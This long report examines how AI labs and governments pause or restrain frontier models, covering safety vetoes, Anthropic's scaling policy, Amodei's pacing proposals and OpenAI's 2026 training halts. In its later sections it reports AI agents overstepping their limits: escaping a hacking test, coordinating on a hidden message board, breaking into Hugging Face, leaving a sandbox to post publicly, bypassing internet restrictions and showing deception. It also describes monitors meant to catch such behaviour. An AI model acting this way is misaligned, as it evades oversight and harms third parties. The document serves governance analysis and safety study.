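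Companies can also limit what the law enforces by publishing one set of rules for legal compliance and another for their own practices. In May, OpenAI (2026) released a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian and European law, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own practices. The *Frontier Governance Framework* states that OpenAI won't deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who decides. According to TensorFeed, Anthropic made a similar split in December 2025 and called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A regulator may therefore find it easier to punish a company for missing a report than for ignoring its safety officer.

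The European Union has more power. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to develop, sell or use a model only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable, and to make particular people responsible for managing those risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the AI Act, the law behind the code, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it refuses.

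The Commission can use this power to stop a model, but the power concerns the European market. It can much more easily take a model away from customers in Europe than from the developer's engineers in the United States. OpenAI has made the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes, but they are unlikely to have much control over a training run in the United States.

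The American government has also stopped a release, using a law that wasn't written for AI safety. In June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model within days of its launch, under an export-control directive that cited national security. So the government can act faster than any lab's board, at least on a public release. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. They don't require anyone to examine whether a model is aligned, or to say what evidence would allow it back.

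The new laws in California and Illinois provide for auditors who can examine a company's safety practices and report what they find. An auditor might discover that management had ignored the head of safety, and the embarrassment might make management more careful next time. But auditors only check decisions, and somebody else has to act on their reports.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has the same weakness. The signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. A company could meet these terms with a committee that only gives advice, and no court can enforce the accord if a company breaks it.

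Amodei wants Congress to go much further. On 30 November he proposed giving the government authority to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. That rule would fill part of the gap in the labs' own procedures, because it would restrict an important internal use without anyone first having to persuade others that the restriction was needed. Defining "use" would be the hard part, since a company's engineers might rely on a model for hundreds of small tasks that all contribute to the next one.

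### Whether safety staff should have a veto

People who want safety staff to have a veto usually argue first that whoever can stop a launch should be independent of those running it. The people running a launch gain revenue and prestige from it, so they are poor judges of whether to delay it. Large companies already apply this reasoning to their accounts. The head of internal audit normally reports to a board committee, so that the chief executive can't suppress an awkward finding.

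OpenAI has arguably moved the other way. In July 2026 it placed its safety department under a vice president who also runs research, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model design and in launch decisions. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had broken up the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, though Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Chen has a point, since problems are easier for safety engineers to fix at the design stage. But someone who reports to the head of research will find it harder to tell the board that research is going too fast. A company could get both benefits by placing safety engineers in the research teams and letting a separate officer decide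 based on the evidence.

Internal audit is a better precedent for independence than for a veto, because auditors report problems but rarely have the power to stop anything. Nuclear regulation is a better precedent for a veto. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can order a reactor to shut down, and in 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years. But the commission is outside the company and has legal powers, so its example mainly supports a public authority like the one Amodei proposes.

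One objection to giving a safety officer a veto is that he could misuse it, blocking a product because he disliked its managers or because he opposed the company's strategy and couldn't win that argument openly. The usual remedy is to limit the power. For example, the officer might have to give written reasons, object only to listed dangers, and stop work for no more than ten days unless the board extended the halt. Even so, three mistaken ten-day halts in a year would delay work by a month, which is a quarter of a four-month lead.

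Another worry is that the officer will block too many models. If a model causes a disaster, people will blame the officer who approved it, but few will blame him for a delay that proves unnecessary. He therefore has a reason to refuse whenever he is unsure, as he usually will be with a new model. OpenAI's rule against a "filibuster" seems to reflect this worry.

Airlines show that two people can each hold a veto without stopping work. In the United States, a scheduled airline flight needs the agreement of both the captain and a dispatcher on the ground, and each may sign the release only if they believe the flight can be made safely. Thousands of flights leave every day under this rule. But captains and dispatchers can settle disagreements with forecasts, fuel tables and decades of accident reports. A lab has nothing nearly as good for deciding whether a model is hiding something, so its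 safety officer would probably refuse more often, and some of those refusals would be mistakes.

A veto can also blur responsibility. Engineers may stop looking for dangers because they expect the safety officer to catch them, and a chief executive can blame the officer for any that are missed. This is a good reason not to let the officer's approval replace everyone else's. Safety cases, which Bowman also wanted, offer a way to divide the work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that the developer be the one to explain why the model is safe enough. The team that wants to use the model would write the case, the officer would decide whether to accept it, and the chief executive would still have to approve the result.

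On balance, the case for a temporary veto is stronger over internal use than over release. Customers, journalists and regulators can see a release, and OpenAI's committee and the European Commission already have some power over it. When a company uses a model internally, often nobody outside knows there is anything to object to. Stopping internal use for ten days would also annoy engineers but wouldn't break promises to customers.

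Even an independent body with a clear right to stop a project can fail to use it. In late 2001 the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio because they suspected cracks in its lid. The owner asked for more time, and the staff let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the lid's steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The Commission's inspector general concluded that the staff had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost of stopping early.

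## Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

The Commission's staff had to decide about Davis-Besse while its owner was asking for more time. A lab can try to avoid such pressure by announcing in advance what would make it stop. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the labs' safety frameworks. It dropped the policy's central promise in February 2026 and later that year made its only publicly known training halts.

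### The rule of 2023

The policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a listed level of dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards. The first version committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't keep up with the required safety procedures. For example, if a model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had neither filters to block such requests nor enough protection for the weights, the company would have to hold the model back and train nothing stronger until it had both.

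Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. When it announced version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It had also expected that no single company could meet the highest levels alone, and had hoped that governments would be helping by then.

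According to TIME's 2024 profile *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei also hoped the pledge would press rivals into similar commitments and eventually lead to binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* three times before 2026 and kept the pause rule each time. Under the May 2025 version, staff assessed a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and the company either continued or had to "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling". The same revision narrowed what ASL-3 security had to cover, shortly before Anthropic activated that standard. Because Anthropic writes the policy itself, it can loosen a requirement to meet a deadline.

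It can also drop the rule. An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for version 3.0 defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought the impression was fair. An earlier description of if-then commitments had included a promise to delay "if needed", and he argued that it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups are not also delaying".

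Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause never bound the company as a whole, because nobody outside Anthropic could stop it from changing the policy. The promise could still bind a product manager who wanted to launch early, and Anthropic credits it with forcing the company to build better filters against weapons requests.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. The article quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral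 commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old rule mainly with a roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. It publicly grades itself on the goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. In the risk reports, it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks.

An appendix contains what remains of the promise to pause. If Anthropic has a significant lead, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. It will also follow the industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, says the old policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching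 the next capability level. Whether it pauses now also depends on what its competitors do.

Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still unclear. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

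This explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other companies and governments, but it is a poor reason to drop the promise to pause. Anthropic had been adding the safeguards whenever it couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it could have continued to do so.

The second reason was that the federal government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety and was slow to act. The third was that the highest safeguards, such as RAND's SL5 security, might be impossible for one company to achieve. If the policy had required SL5, Anthropic might have had to stop for years.

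Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, and it deserves some credit for admitting the problem instead. But a rule that stops a company when it can't make its product safe is supposed to hurt the company in this situation. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The unconditional pledge lasted 29 months, and there is no public sign that it stopped a training run.

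### When stopping alone lowers the risk

Anthropic justifies version 3.0 by arguing that if one developer pauses while others go on without strong safeguards, the world could become more dangerous overall. It argues that the least careful developers will then set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and its rival has a 10 per cent chance, independently. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.96 × 0.90, or 13.6 per cent. If the careful lab stops and the rival carries on as before, the total falls to 10 per cent. Stopping increases the total risk only if it pushes the rival's risk above 13.6 per cent.

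| Careful lab's risk | Rival's risk | Total if both continue | Rise in the rival's risk that would cancel the benefit of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 points |
| 4% | 10% | 13.6% | 3.6 points |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 9 points |

If the careful lab paused, the risk from its rival might well rise, because the rival could win the lab's customers and researchers and would have one fewer competitor shaming it into better safeguards. The risk might also fall, because a company with no competitor close behind has less reason to hurry, and the rival would have nobody ahead of it to copy.

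Anthropic's argument is therefore weaker the more dangerous a lab's own models are. The old rule would have required a pause only if a model needed safeguards that Anthropic didn't have, which is closer to the bottom row than the top. A defender could reply that a single year is too short a period to consider, because a lab that falls behind loses influence over every later and more dangerous model. That is a serious objection to stopping permanently, but a leading lab wouldn't lose its place by pausing for a few weeks.

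In one early case, Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT and the race began anyway. TIME estimated that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei said two years later that he suspected the decision was right but that this was "not totally clear-cut". Anthropic was still at the frontier in March 2024, when it released a model that was by some measures the best available to the public.

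### Promises that wait for somebody else

A lab with a lead can stop for as long as the lead lasts without being overtaken, and version 3.0 sensibly retains a promise for that situation. But the lab has to know it is ahead. If two labs each believe the other is slightly ahead, both could continue without breaking this promise.

A promise that depends on all the rivals stopping is weaker still. If five labs each promise to stop if the other four do, they can all keep training for ever without breaking their word. Even if each of the other four has an independent 80 per cent chance of stopping, the chance that all four stop is only about 41 per cent. In June 2026 Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, called Anthropic's offer to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept".

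Treaties deal with this by taking effect only after enough states have ratified them. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, required ratification by at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, so no government had to give up anything first. Labs could do the same, but they would need a common trigger and some way to check on one another.

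In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a trigger for pausing AI development in *Coordinated pausing*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Under their five-step scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and stops publishing related research. Other developers are told and do the same. They all then investigate the danger, add safeguards, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

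Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to hold developers to a pausing scheme: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, and law. Public pressure needs the least preparation but gives the least assurance. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent thought labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the scheme left undecided which capabilities were dangerous enough to require a pause, and Anthropic later had a lot of trouble with this question.

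Competition law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Alaga and Schuett thought that having a third party pass on the warnings might avoid some of the difficulty. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's head of internal research, and Jack Clark, its policy chief, later wrote a proposal raising the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) summarises it as a worldwide agreement to pause or at least slow new frontier models. After the proposal, in June 2026, Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

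In July, employees of the labs joined in with an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi reported that it had 1,224 signatures and that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The letter warned that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools to set the pace of automated AI development.

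The letter's signatories asked for the ability to slow down, but not for anyone to slow down yet, so signing it required little of the companies. The number of signatures matters more. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 how much influence a threat to leave could have, and here more than a thousand people at competing labs expressed the same concern by signing. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed starting sooner with American regulation, which doesn't have to wait for an international agreement.

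### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. Two developments had convinced him. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack did little damage, but he feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

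He still thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had models worth studying, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good argument for pausing when it will be most useful, but it doesn't help a lab that has no lead left by then. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan to save a lead for later follows similar reasoning.

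Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first. He stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the essay as an attempt to hold back China. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares.

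The second essay, on 30 November, went further. Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, citing authoritarian rivals, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, but he added in brackets that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise is unilateral, like the 2023 rule, and doesn't mention rivals. However, it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, whereas the 2023 rule named capabilities and safeguards that somebody could check.

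thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. He wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If the answer is yes, the disagreement is about China and the other labs. If it is no, even a perfect treaty wouldn't persuade Amodei to stop, and his argument rests on how hard he thinks alignment is.

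### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

| What Anthropic halted | Stage | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | General release | February to June | Releases of other models |
| Cybersecurity evaluations run by outsiders | Evaluation | Part of the summer | Other testing |
| Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Training | Several weeks in the summer | Other training |
| The next frontier model | Pretraining | November to January at the earliest | Smaller research projects |
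| One frontier model | Full internal deployment | Not announced | Use of earlier models |
| Some new frontier models | General release | Until safeguards against misuse improve | Updates to Mythos and Fable |

Anthropic probably lost more by holding back Mythos than by holding back any of the others. Amodei wrote in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for the public when it announced the model in April. Delaying a release protects the public only if the lab can keep the model to itself, and according to Tech Trenches an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day of the announcement.

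The summer halts followed Anthropic's disclosure in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The company stopped the outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended the riskier training environments while it tightened security. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks anything resembling an attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Because the halts responded to a known failure, employees could see their purpose and tell when the work was done.

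Amodei said that the pretraining delay, by contrast, was not prompted by an incident and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. Mathur reports that the company used the time to move dozens of technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. This partly solves Arnold's problem of what a hundred researchers should do during a pause. Anthropic was also improving its training data and, before using major new algorithms, had begun to check whether they would make a model harder to monitor.

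As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy triggered any of these halts. Managers decided on each one. The company had argued in February that it couldn't promise to pause alone, but by November it was pausing alone, for at least six weeks. The two positions are consistent, since a company that can absorb a short delay may not be able to absorb an unlimited one. But the voluntary delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a limited promise, such as to pause for a fixed number of weeks whenever a model failed a test.

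### The fourteen-day wait

Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. It can use the model for safety and security research sooner, once staff have confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Amodei thinks the wait could prevent fully automatic recursive self-improvement, in which each AI designs its successor and people no longer have time to study any of them. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and investors, and reports that the company may lengthen it.

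The rule would slow today's research very little. Researchers can keep using the old model during the 14-day wait, so they lose only the new model's improvement. If the new model makes research 20 per cent faster, the wait puts them a little over two days behind. The wait would slow research much more if AI did all the work and could train a successor almost instantly, because there would be a 14-day delay before each generation could build the next.

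| Length of wait | Research time lost per model today | Most generations possible in a year if AI did all the work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 10 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 15 days | 4 |

The 14-day version would still allow 26 generations a year, far too many for people to understand, so it can only be a trial of the idea. It would be a small burden, which is a good reason to start now, while a mistake in the rules would do little harm. A company that had never gone without its newest model for two weeks would find 90 days very hard.

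The exemption will be the difficult part because research on making a model follow instructions better can improve both its safety and its usefulness, and Anthropic decides for itself which of the two a project is for. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei doesn't say who checks the 14 days or whether anyone keeps a log. An embedded evaluator could check the 14 days and keep the log.

### What Amodei asked Congress for

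Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and proposed a law based on five principles. The fullest summary is Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

- Companies would assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
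- A government agency, or testers it licenses, would examine the models, and the authorities could block release, training or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models above certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

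The last principle closely resembles the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, except that the government would decide whether the safeguards were good enough. The principle would apply to every lab at or near the frontier, so no company would have to stop alone. If Congress passed it, Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own rule would largely disappear, at least with respect to its American rivals.

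The proposals had grown stronger during the year. In June Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block or deter the deployment of dangerous models. By November Amodei wanted that power to cover training and internal use too. He also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and said obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

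A draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress was much weaker. Tech Trenches describes the 37-page text, which leaked in October. Only the Commerce Department could have gone to court to stop a model, and only by showing that a disaster on the scale covered by SB 53 (over 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses) was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reports, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part. The draft may have been a guess at what Congress would pass, but it is better evidence of what Anthropic was then asking legislators to do than the November essay, which named no bill text or sponsor.

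thezvi agrees with Amodei about liability and state law but worries that a careless company could satisfy the first two principles with paperwork. A tester needs the right to reject a risk assessment as inadequate, and somebody has to decide what adequate means. Tech Trenches has the opposite complaint, that the rules would suit a company that has just raised $81 billion better than a small lab trying to catch up. That cost is real, though an exemption for challengers would leave the public exposed to any of them that succeeded.

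### Whether anyone can check the delay

No one outside Anthropic saw its original plan to start pretraining in November, and perhaps no one outside will see the run begin. The company will decide for itself in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough. It says it will extend the delay if they haven't, but it hasn't published a list of what must be finished first.

Anthropic had also disclosed the delay before 30 November. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it told investors that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches takes this as a sign of marketing, since Anthropic disclosed the delay as a risk before the share sale, then presented it as an act of leadership eleven days after trading began. But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay was real, and even Tech Trenches accepts that something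 changed.

The delay's effect on Anthropic is harder to judge, but six weeks without pretraining could set the company back by much less than six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and the best ideas from those weeks can go into the January run. Anthropic could use the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers or refine existing models in the meantime. It released Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays", but he gave no figure.

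The shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. The rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, because they could have read about it in October and funds that track the MSCI indexes had to buy the shares that day.

METR had researchers inside Anthropic in October, before the original start date. According to thezvi, the labs haven't given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, so METR may not have seen the schedule. If it did, a short statement from METR confirming both dates would settle most of this dispute without revealing anything a rival could use.

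### The threshold Anthropic may have crossed

Version 3.0 also contains a threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic's working definition is a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that they seemed to have crossed the threshold, as thezvi reports.

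The two measurements differ slightly. Anthropic's definition concerns the speed-up that a model could cause, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for only about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If progress went from 1 to 1.9, AI's share would bring it to about 1.7, slightly below the threshold. But METR compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic's definition uses 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. If progress was already faster in the later period, the threshold is easier to reach than METR's figure suggests. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence isn't enough to settle whether it is correct, and Anthropic redacted much of the rest.

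Anthropic doesn't appear to have said publicly since then whether it thinks the threshold has been crossed. In August it had said the acceleration was less than a factor of two, in the cautious wording that METR criticised.

Under the 2023 rule, a company that crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards had to stop scaling. Version 3.0 recommends that any developer at this level have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, and controls that even its chief executive can't get around. Anthropic's own plan is less strict. The company promises ambitious security research, central records of all its critical AI development, systematic alignment assessments and a risk report with at least one outside reviewer. If Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, it would have to give the public that review, but it could keep training unless it also judged that it had a significant lead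 or that its rivals were following the same rules.

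## OpenAI's halts of 2026

OpenAI's main training halts of 2026 came after accidents, whereas Anthropic delayed its next model in November without waiting for one. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI held back some of its training until late August. In September it stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and cancelled the release of a new model during the pause.

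A lab can stop in time only if its staff notice the danger, someone with authority hears about it, and that person is willing to accept a delay. In July, OpenAI failed well before anyone had to decide whether to accept one.

### Eight weeks of warnings

In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board. The team also saw some agents getting online, though many of the agents in these experiments were supposed to work alone and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders dealing with the agents in early July did not know the message board existed.

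A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced it to agents using the message board to move through OpenAI's network, and that the people on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 4 July the agents overloaded the software service, and it went down. The security team removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board.

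Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the evaluation, and the next day its investigators found evidence that its own agents were responsible. By then about eight weeks had passed since the first sighting, 23 days since the June alert, and nine days since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

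Shutting the agents down also took longer than OpenAI first thought. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using this family of research models was off. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company found and shut down one more version on 29 July. OpenAI apparently didn't know everywhere the models were running, which a company needs to know to stop them.

The May sighting was a near miss, and on an aircraft carrier it would have been reported to the whole crew. If the people who rebuilt the service in July had known about it, they might have asked, before letting the tests resume, what the agents were saying to each other. The June decision is more worrying, because the people on call had seen part of the problem and judged it not serious enough to stop the evaluation. They seem to have had the authority to stop it, but no rule made stopping the default.

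OpenAI has since introduced a rule for its most serious alerts that gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before the run is paused. The monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a run could continue for about an hour after detection. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, and eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

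### Why the monitors were off

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. It ran them on much of its frontier training and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI made it after learning what the agents did.

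The agents also lacked many of the safeguards that protect customers. In a later test, a model was over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it when OpenAI added the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a reason to remove some of the safeguards, because it can't measure how well a model hacks if the model refuses to. But a monitor that only watches doesn't interfere with the measurement, so OpenAI could have left it on.

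OpenAI had recently had a similar problem with another use of its models. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During a limited internal trial, it was told to post some results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. Where earlier models had given up, it spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then posted the results on a public website.

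OpenAI suspended employees' access to the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of checking each action separately. When staff replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor, including a command to kill every process the model could reach on one machine, which failed only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access.

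This pause went well. The trial was small, people were watching, and OpenAI had a testable reason for restarting. By July the company knew that persistent models look for ways out of their sandboxes, but it still ran a highly persistent research model in evaluations without the monitors. It published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the day it linked its agents to Hugging Face.

### What OpenAI stopped

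| Halt | Trigger, and who noticed | Delay before OpenAI acted | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use of the long-horizon model, first half of 2026 | Staff watching a limited trial saw it get round its restrictions | Not announced | Employees' access | Retraining and testing the model | New safeguards had to work in replays of past failures |
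| Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI's investigators traced to its agents, and early test results on Astra | About eight weeks from the first warning to the first emergency stops | Training of the latest models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research and customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | The same attack and test results | The same eight weeks | The whole run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | New safety and security requirements in place |
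| Most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | A research model got limited internet access through a configuration error; OpenAI contained it | Apparently less than a day | Reinforcement learning and internal use | Tests in which AI agents attacked OpenAI's defences | Repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, announced 28 September | OpenAI's researchers found deception and overreach in tests | None known; customers never had the model | Release | Plans for more training from the same base model | None; OpenAI will build later models instead |

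OpenAI ordered the August halts because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra, which took no part in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes an emergency stop right after the attack was discovered, when the company suspended use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or reach the internet. Staff then decided case by case what could resume, and moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first.

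*The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, reproduces an August letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders held OpenAI to its 2025 promise to halt development of "Critical" models until safeguards were ready. OpenAI paused a significant number of Astra projects but allowed others to continue under its strictest controls. On 28 August it restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was "Critical" and judged the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI can say it kept its promise because the safeguards came before the restart, but it also chose the safeguards and decided that they were sufficient.

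The halts were expensive, though outsiders can't say how expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, 2026) cites experts who said the computing power for investigating the attack probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. The two-week pause and the September pause add up to 25 days, or about a fifth of a four-month lead. OpenAI probably lost less time than that, since much other work continued in August.

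The new monitoring may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. For every 100 units of computing power that OpenAI monitors, it spends roughly 20 more on the monitoring. With a fixed supply of chips, it would get about 83 units of monitored work instead of 100, which over a year is like stopping this work for nearly nine weeks. OpenAI's willingness to accept this loss every day is better evidence that its priorities have changed than a pause that ends after two weeks.

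### How the September pause ended

OpenAI counts the September pause from the 20th. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent got around its internet restrictions that day and queried an outside chatbot. This did far less harm than in July, but OpenAI responded by stopping training on all its most capable models.

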